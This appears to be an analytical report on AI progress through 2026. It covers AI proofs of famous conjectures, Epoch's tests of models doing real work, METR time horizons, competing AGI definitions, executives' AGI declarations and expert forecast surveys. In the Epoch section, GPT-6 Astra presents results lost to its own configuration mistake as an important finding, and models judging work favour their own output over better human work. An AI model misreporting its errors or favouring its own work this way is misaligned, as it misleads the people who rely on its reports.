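The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they object to treating this as the goal. They argue that mathematicians want to understand, and that a famous problem is useful because a person who solves it has almost always had a new idea. Colleagues then spend years discussing and simplifying the idea, until a student can learn it from a textbook. If a model produces the solution and the company moves on to the next problem, perhaps nobody will do this work. The medallists also complain that companies rush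 to announce results without isolating what is new or citing the people whose earlier work the model used.

Some mathematicians also doubt the companies' motives. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write an earlier protest called the Leiden Declaration, said the leading laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). According to the same report, Terence Tao had just appeared in an OpenAI video praising what its products could do for research. He signed the medallists' declaration three months later, so he is unlikely to have signed it out of hostility to AI.

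More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but others disagreed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation and then proofs by computer. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He thinks it may take many people to interpret what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does with human work.

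Nguyen's example supports his argument less than it seems to, because whoever wrote each part of the classification understood that part. The AI proofs give some support to both sides. Any specialist can study the five pages on invariant subspaces and look for the idea in them, but nobody outside OpenAI can learn much from an unreleased proof of 1,147 pages. As evidence about AGI, the medallists' argument resembles Chollet's point about chess. Solving a famous problem is good evidence that a person has wide understanding, but it may be weaker evidence that a machine does. The proofs are still significant evidence, since nobody had given these models a method for proving VP ≠ VNP.

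### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI's researchers, designers and writers mostly work on computers, so their work ought to suit a language model. In February 2026 one of the researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his own job, and the models failed every task. Epoch then turned the idea into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks. These included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating data centers and planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

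Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so this score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. If a person had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

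In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have noticed the mistake and started again. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced an overcrowded chart, while Epoch's designer drew a clean and simple one.

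The second round, published in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested newer models and reached the same conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. Two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor, though not as well as an employee. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying which findings mattered.

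Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Their 17-point difference at real work therefore suggests that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well models do such work. However, Epoch is one small organisation with high standards, and eleven or so tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

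Other tests of paid work give very different figures:

| Test, 2026 | Tasks | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, July | Freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis | 15.8% as good as a professional's work |
| Berkeley benchmark, July | Work tasks from real jobs | About 25% completed |
| APEX-Agents | Tasks of several hours in banking, law and consulting | 75.5% |

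These figures come from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor sells its services to AI developers, but that may not be why its figure is much higher, since the tests cover different jobs and models and have different requirements. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare the AI's finished project with one that a client paid a professional to do, and a project that is nearly good enough counts as a failure.

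### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can finish. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. They then had models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people had needed. A model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve predicts a 50% success rate.

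Suppose that the curve for some model is

p = 1 / (1 + t / h),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the time horizon. If h is four hours, the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people four hours. It succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, since 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8, and at 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. (METR also estimates how steeply each model's curve falls, which this formula leaves out.) An employer who needed 80% reliability would therefore have to give this model much shorter tasks than its headline figure suggests.

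A model with a time horizon of four hours may need only minutes to do a task that takes a person four hours. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything a person does in an afternoon, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can score most of them.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. If both figures are right, the horizon doubled every three months between the two models. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 6 to 98 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, leaving too few hard ones to show where it would fail. Companies have since released several stronger models, and measuring them properly requires longer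 tasks.

METR also tested how much automatic scoring misses by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source software projects (*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, 2025). The model's code passed the projects' own automatic tests on 38% of the tasks. People who reviewed the passing code judged that none of it was ready to use. It typically lacked documentation or enough tests of its own, or was hard to read.

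### Why proofs are easier to improve than reports

Lean can accept or reject a proof without a person's help, so developers can reward a model for correct proofs as they do for correct sums. They can also throw away its failures. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving some theorem each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

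1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993.

The computer finds the correct proof among the 500, and the company publishes it. If the same model had a 1% chance of designing a chart that Epoch would accept, someone at Epoch would have to look through up to 500 charts to find a good one, and it would be quicker to draw the chart themselves. Part of the gap therefore comes from how people measure proofs and ordinary work. A published proof is often the best of many attempts, while Epoch's score is the average quality of first attempts.

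Success is also easier to specify in mathematics than in ordinary work. A mathematician can describe an open problem completely in a page or so, whereas much of what makes a research report good is never written down and depends on who will read it and what they already know. The models' failures at Epoch fit this explanation. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but worse when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

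But automatic scoring can't be the whole explanation. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a new way of training AI, and compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that the models hadn't seen. A computer can measure how much a training method helps, much as it can check a proof. Yet after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the models' best efforts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Each experiment is slow and expensive, which rules out trying thousands of ideas, and a disappointing result doesn't show whether to improve the idea or drop it. The study used only one human method for comparison, presumably a good one, so the test was hard.

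### Is the gap growing?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change, and they don't assume that automated research would lead to a superintelligence. On their view, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be little evidence of when AI will be able to run a research group or a hospital ward.

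Others think the gap is closing. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, quotes a figure of 16.1% as a sign of rising automation. Either figure is about a sixfold increase in nine months, on work that people have to judge by eye. Between Epoch's two rounds, the leading Claude model went from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting about 82%. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates it. They expect more tasks to follow as models pass the threshold. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are hard to describe.

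These two views conflict less than they appear to. AI can improve quickly at ordinary work and even faster at mathematics, and no common scale exists for measuring the difference. Models are clearly getting better at both, and in November 2026 they were much further ahead in mathematics. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is some evidence that the skills models learn from checkable problems carry over to open-ended ones. If they do, progress in mathematics is an early sign of progress elsewhere. If they mostly don't, developers will need another way to give models feedback on the quality of their open-ended work.

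The obvious candidate for the judge is another model. If it judged as well as an expert, developers could discard bad research reports and charts and train on the rest, much as they now do with proofs. In Epoch's November study, the models weren't yet good enough judges, because they preferred their own output to better work by people.

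## What does AGI mean, and has it arrived?

By late 2026, AI could settle famous conjectures but could not do any of Epoch's tasks to the standard of an employee. Whether such AI counts as AGI depends on how many kinds of task an AGI must handle, how well, and with how much help. In September, two of the industry's best-known executives said that AGI had arrived, but neither named a test that could show whether they were right.

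### The September declarations

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Brockman also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. He had been vaguer before the launch, guessing in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He added that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't turned out that way.

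Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sounded much less impressed by the term two days earlier. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast. The second remark was probably more tentative than that report suggests. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) quotes him at greater length, saying he was "going to say" it, and *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) also reports that he almost called it that. In the same interview he said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance. He and Brockman therefore disagreed mainly about whether the word was worth using.

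Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," crediting Astra. This was his second declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports that Huang said AI already could, then added that the company needn't stay that valuable. Later in the conversation he said the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia were zero. In August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone.

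### The original meaning

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper for a nanotechnology conference. He meant machines that rival or surpass the human brain and can take over essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and some colleagues were looking for a title for a book about machines with general abilities. By then people used "AI" for everything from chess programs to spam filters, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same phrase Gubrud had used. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Gubrud, a stranger to the participants, joined an online discussion around 2005 to say that he had used it first.

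Goertzel's book defined AGI as systems that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, can learn to solve problems nobody knew about when the systems were built, and have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control. This definition is vague because it sets no minimum for variety, but it doesn't require a machine to match people, let alone beat them. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

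### Three ways to set the bar

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition doesn't require a system to think as people do or be conscious. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and regulation. A task can also lose value because machines do it. If software made translation almost free, translation would make up less of the economy, and a system that was good at it would be no closer to meeting the charter's definition.

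OpenAI also defines AGI more loosely as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is the definition Brockman had in mind in September. Johnson asks which humans this means, what the machine must do better than they do, and what tools it may use.

In 2023, researchers at DeepMind proposed scoring AI systems separately on breadth and skill. *Levels of AGI* classes systems as narrow or general, and rates their skill from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to better than everyone. It rated Deep Blue and AlphaGo as narrow but near the top for skill, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. A competent AGI must at least match the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and judging its own work. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of the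 paper still said that no system had reached this level.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the most detailed definition of AGI, as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten abilities from a well-tested psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and made each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but no points for storing long-term memories.

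Such a total can hide a serious gap. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score 90%, even if the tenth were the ability to form new memories. A person with that gap would struggle in almost any job, however well they did on everything else. In March 2026, DeepMind suggested a stricter rule. DeepMind also lists ten faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, but requires a system to at least match the median adult in every one.

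### The case that AGI is here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Their reason was that the language models of the time could do a wide range of tasks nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and awkward but, like its successors, general-purpose. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He thinks language is special because a model that has mastered it can attempt an open-ended set of tasks.

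Musser points out that language doesn't play this part in people. Someone with brain damage may lose the ability to speak or understand words and still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas accepts this, but says that language models have no such clear division between language and reasoning. His claim that these models are AGI is also easier to defend than it sounds, since DeepMind's researchers agreed that they were general. The researchers called the models "emerging AGI", and the difference is mostly about whether a system needs a minimum level of skill to count as AGI.

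Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and data science, made the bolder claim that it does. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, summarises their definition of general intelligence as breadth together with depth, but not perfection or universality. They object to requiring that an AGI do almost everything people can do. If that means everything that at least one person can do, no individual has general intelligence either. As evidence they cite GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, the Olympiad gold medals, help with proving new theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. Most of the proofs of 2026 came after they wrote, so their evidence for depth is now much better.

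In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and his co-authors replied that Chen and colleagues had confused success at particular tasks with intelligence and had changed the meaning of AGI. The second charge is only half right, because Gubrud's definition was about as demanding as Marcus would like, but Goertzel's required variety and new learning without setting a human standard.

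A better reply to the point about individuals is that they can learn new skills. A lawyer can't bake bread for a living, but she could learn to in a few months and still be able to practise law. When people call human intelligence general, they mean this ability to learn as much as anything a person can do today. A model should therefore get credit for what it can learn as well as what it already knows, and the most serious doubts about current models are about their ability to learn.

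### What the models still lack

Once training ends, a language model's weights stay the same until the company trains it again, and the model can keep what it works out during a job only as text to read later. It lacks what researchers call continual learning. Developers make up for this by letting agents write notes to themselves, which Brockman told Stratechery had worked far better than almost anyone would have thought reasonable two years earlier. He considers it a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or on a scratchpad, as long as it learns from its users and adapts to them.

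In principle he is right, and people keep notebooks too. But a note can hold only what the model can put into words, and much of what an employee learns in the first year is tacit. Huxiu adds that the shorthand Astra invented for the ARC-AGI-3 games was no use to it after a game ended. That may be due as much to the test, which treats every game separately, as to Astra.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how much text models need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million, while DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, several thousand times as much. This difference matters a great deal if intelligence is efficiency at learning,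 as Chollet holds, but not under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by the work a system can do. It also suggests that models will be weakest where little text exists.

Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it has no creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. By December, Claude had built a counterexample that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, which made this criticism hard to maintain for AI in general. It may still be right about Astra. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

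Autonomy is another weak point. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved every leave request, and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop is weak evidence, but it does not support Huang's March claim about billion-dollar companies.

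### Ten tasks and some older tests

Marcus has tried to say in advance what would change his mind. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and is much more optimistic about AI, drew up ten tasks for a bet, at 10 to 1 odds, on what AI could do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following a new film and knowing when to laugh, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing large programs without bugs, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. They would take success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

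In September Marcus thought Astra met only one or two of the criteria, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that it meets the criterion on video games, and Claude Fable 5.2's translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is good evidence that it meets the one on proofs. But these are two models from different companies, and generality requires one system that can do both.

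In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) presents the tasks as things a well-educated adult can do. That is true of the film and video game tasks, but very few adults of any education can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Two other tasks also call for prize-winning work, namely books that could win a Pulitzer and discoveries that could win a Nobel. A system must do eight of the ten tasks to pass, so one that did all but these three would fail. Passing would therefore be very impressive, but failing would not show that a system was less general than an ordinary person.

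The AGI Society, which runs the field's main conference, took a broader approach a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over more than seventy years. Several involve practical tasks. In the coffee test, a robot has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the robot student test, a robot has to take a university course alongside people and pass. In the employment test, which Nilsson proposed, a machine has to do the jobs that people are paid to do. For other tests, such as Turing's, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models because nobody had published any for Astra.

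Astra's scores on newer tests vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on operating a computer, but 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary office processes. The AGI Society notes that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single one, because of the word "general". He is also confident that someone will find a trivial task that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

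### Is the concept any use?

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, think the debate is a mistake. They argue that AGI doesn't refer to any particular technology, and that people define it to suit their finances or ideology. In their view, the word makes a program that is only good at predicting words seem ready to take over public services or do science by itself, and it helps technology companies collect money and avoid accountability while governments put off dealing with present problems.

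Much of this fairly describes how people use the word, but a vague term can still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly when a child becomes an adult, yet a toddler is clearly not one. Deep Blue was clearly not an AGI, and a system that could learn and do any job as well as the people now doing it clearly would be. Hanna and Bender's claim that chatbots do one thing is also harder to defend now. Models produce their output by predicting words, but that output now includes proofs, working programs and winning moves in unfamiliar games.

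Huxiu instead concludes from the disagreement that AI can't have crossed the threshold, because the dispute would be over if it had. This doesn't follow, since two people who agree on every fact about Astra can still disagree about whether it is AGI if one uses the definition in OpenAI's charter and the other uses the one in Goertzel's book.

### Definition by definition

The evidence for and against looks very different depending on the definition.

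| Definition | Requirement | Evidence met | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2000s | Solves varied problems, learns new ones, has some self-understanding | Wide range of tasks; quick learning of new games | Learning that lasts; any agreed measure of self-understanding |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Beats people at most paid work, largely by itself | Mathematics and much programming | Most office work to a professional standard; nearly all physical work |
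| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Does many tasks without separate training | Met by the language models of 2023 | Little |
| DeepMind's "competent AGI", 2023 | Matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Far above the median in mathematics and languages | Reliable planning and judgement of its own work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | 57 points out of 100 for GPT-5 | Long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero |
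| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Breadth and depth without perfection | Olympiad gold; new theorems | An agreed standard for how much depth is enough |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten set tasks | Probably new games and the translation of proofs | Most of the other eight |

If AGI mainly means breadth, it arrived some years before Astra, but it has not yet arrived by the definition in OpenAI's charter. The best system in the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work on about one project in six, and the index included only projects that could be done on a computer. If AGI means AI with the breadth of human intelligence, it probably hasn't arrived either, mainly because AI can't learn a new job over months and retain what it has learned, as a person can. Keeping notes might close that gap without any change to how models work, but it had not done so in 2026.

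### Who gains from a declaration

For years, a declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft a lot of money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and got the right to sell its "pre-AGI" technology. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would have no rights to later technology. At first, OpenAI's board was to decide when that had happened. A later agreement, which the news site The Information described in 2024, defined AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. This test did not measure intelligence, but an accountant could check whether it had been met, unlike the definition in OpenAI's charter.

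Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, it could stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft if it declared AGI and a panel of independent experts confirmed the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). This gave OpenAI a direct financial reason to say that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft one to deny it. The companies removed that incentive in April 2026. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). Brockman's remarks in September therefore did not trigger a payment or a panel review. When a reporter asked him whether he was formally announcing AGI, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement, according to Huxiu.

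Companies still have other financial interests in claiming AGI. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $852 billion, and Walsh thinks it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). In his post, Huang advertised the 100,000 Nvidia chips that had trained Astra and the 400,000 to follow. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next day of trading.

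None of this makes the claim false, as The Next Web also says. Sceptics such as Marcus have interests too. He has a bet to win and a reputation for doubting AI, but that is no reason to dismiss Astra's failures. Interests matter most when people choose a definition of AGI, because they can pick one that AI has already met. The consultancy Forrester had forecast that the first stage of AGI would work within a specific domain under close supervision, and in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* it reported that this stage had begun. MYCIN, which advised on infections while a physician supplied the facts and made the decisions, already partly met that standard in the 1970s.

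## Did the milestones change what experts and the public expected?

Many milestones preceded the public announcements of September 2026, and each supposedly made people expect AGI sooner. Surveys of AI researchers fit this idea for ChatGPT but not for AlphaGo. In the six years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved by only one year. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, researchers brought their estimate forward by 13 years. Public expectations are harder to trace because few people measured them before ChatGPT.

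### Researchers after AlphaGo

Katja Grace and her colleagues began their series of surveys in May 2016, seven weeks after AlphaGo's match with Lee. They wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences and got 352 replies (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). Grace's team asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

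Each researcher gave three dates or probabilities, and the team fitted a curve to them. It then averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. A single date can hide wide disagreement. If one researcher sees a 90% chance by 2050 and another sees 10%, the average for 2050 is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected such machines in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected them in 74 years.

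The team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the results:

| Survey | Replies | Even odds that machines beat people at every task | Even odds that machines could do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold and GPT-3 all appeared between the first two surveys, yet the predicted date for AI to be able to do every task hardly changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 in which the predicted date was also 2060. Among respondents who had also taken part in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was small enough to be due to chance.

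AlphaGo may have had an effect before May 2016 that these surveys missed. In the best earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. The experts put even odds at around 2040 to 2050, but this milestone ought to come sooner than the one in the later surveys. Toby Walsh used the same definition as Müller and Bostrom early in 2017, and AI experts' median answer was 2061, later than the answer from before AlphaGo.

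The two surveys reached different people, so their results don't show that AlphaGo made experts more sceptical. Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the most cited authors in AI. People who go to AGI conferences probably expect AGI sooner than other researchers do.

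### Thirteen years earlier

The 2022 and 2023 surveys were only about fourteen months apart. In that time, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and rival chatbots came out, as did two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every job moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but found that this made little difference.

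Nobody asked the researchers why they had changed their minds, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanation. They became much more optimistic about machines doing everything, but not about most of the particular tasks they were asked about. Both surveys covered the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and on average the expected date came forward by only one year. For 11 of the tasks it moved later. Perhaps ChatGPT persuaded researchers that one system could learn many tasks, so each would not need its own breakthrough. Or perhaps the mood of the year influenced their answers to the broad question. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

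### How the wording changes the date

In 2023 the surveyed researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every job 69 years after they could do every task, even though jobs consist of tasks and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before the respondents who were asked about jobs estimated when all of them could be automated, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that machines would take over very late. Thinking about particular jobs may have made complete automation seem further away.

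The dates also depend on whether the researchers were asked for a number of years or a probability. The team asked half of them how many years it would take for the chance that AI could do every task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Their answers put the 50% mark 17 years away. The team asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, and those answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. The two questions are equivalent, and nobody knows which gives better forecasts, so the team averages the results.

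Neither effect can explain the change between 2022 and 2023, because the team worded the questions the same way both times. Even the 34-year answer is shorter than the combined answer in 2022, which was 37 years. It is therefore fairly certain that the forecasts became shorter, but the date 2047 is still uncertain.

### Forecasts that missed

Researchers' forecasts about particular milestones have often been wrong. AI beat the top human players at Go about a decade before most people expected. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%.

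Forecasts were furthest off on the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In 2023 researchers gave AI even odds of solving problems like these by about 2050. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median expert on the institute's new panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. The proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, both on the list, came in the autumn of 2026.

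But researchers overestimated progress on some tasks. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and AI to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, only around 2050. In 2023 they still expected the laundry milestone to be reached sometime in the next ten years. Folding laundry, which almost anyone can do, is another case of Moravec's paradox.

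Forecasts of human-level AI have an even worse reputation. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 dated predictions and found that they contradicted one another considerably. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake. The public version of the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

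Collections of published predictions are also skewed because people with a striking date in mind are more likely to publish one. When Donald Michie polled computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them thought human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). That was a much better forecast than Simon's or the ones in *Life*, so experts as a group were less reckless than their most famous members. But the database apparently counts the whole poll as one prediction. A later study by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known predictions, including Dreyfus's critique, and found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than their judgement.

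### Forecasts in 2026

The forecasts that people made in 2026 range from the next year to the middle of the century:

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that could replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, November | "Minimal AGI" | About 65% before 2028 |
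| Demis Hassabis, October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Superforecasters, spring | AI better than leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if this century |
| Experts, spring | The same | 2050, if this century |

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman. Its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). By April, Kokotajlo had moved his date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028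 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's August update changed little (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*; Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

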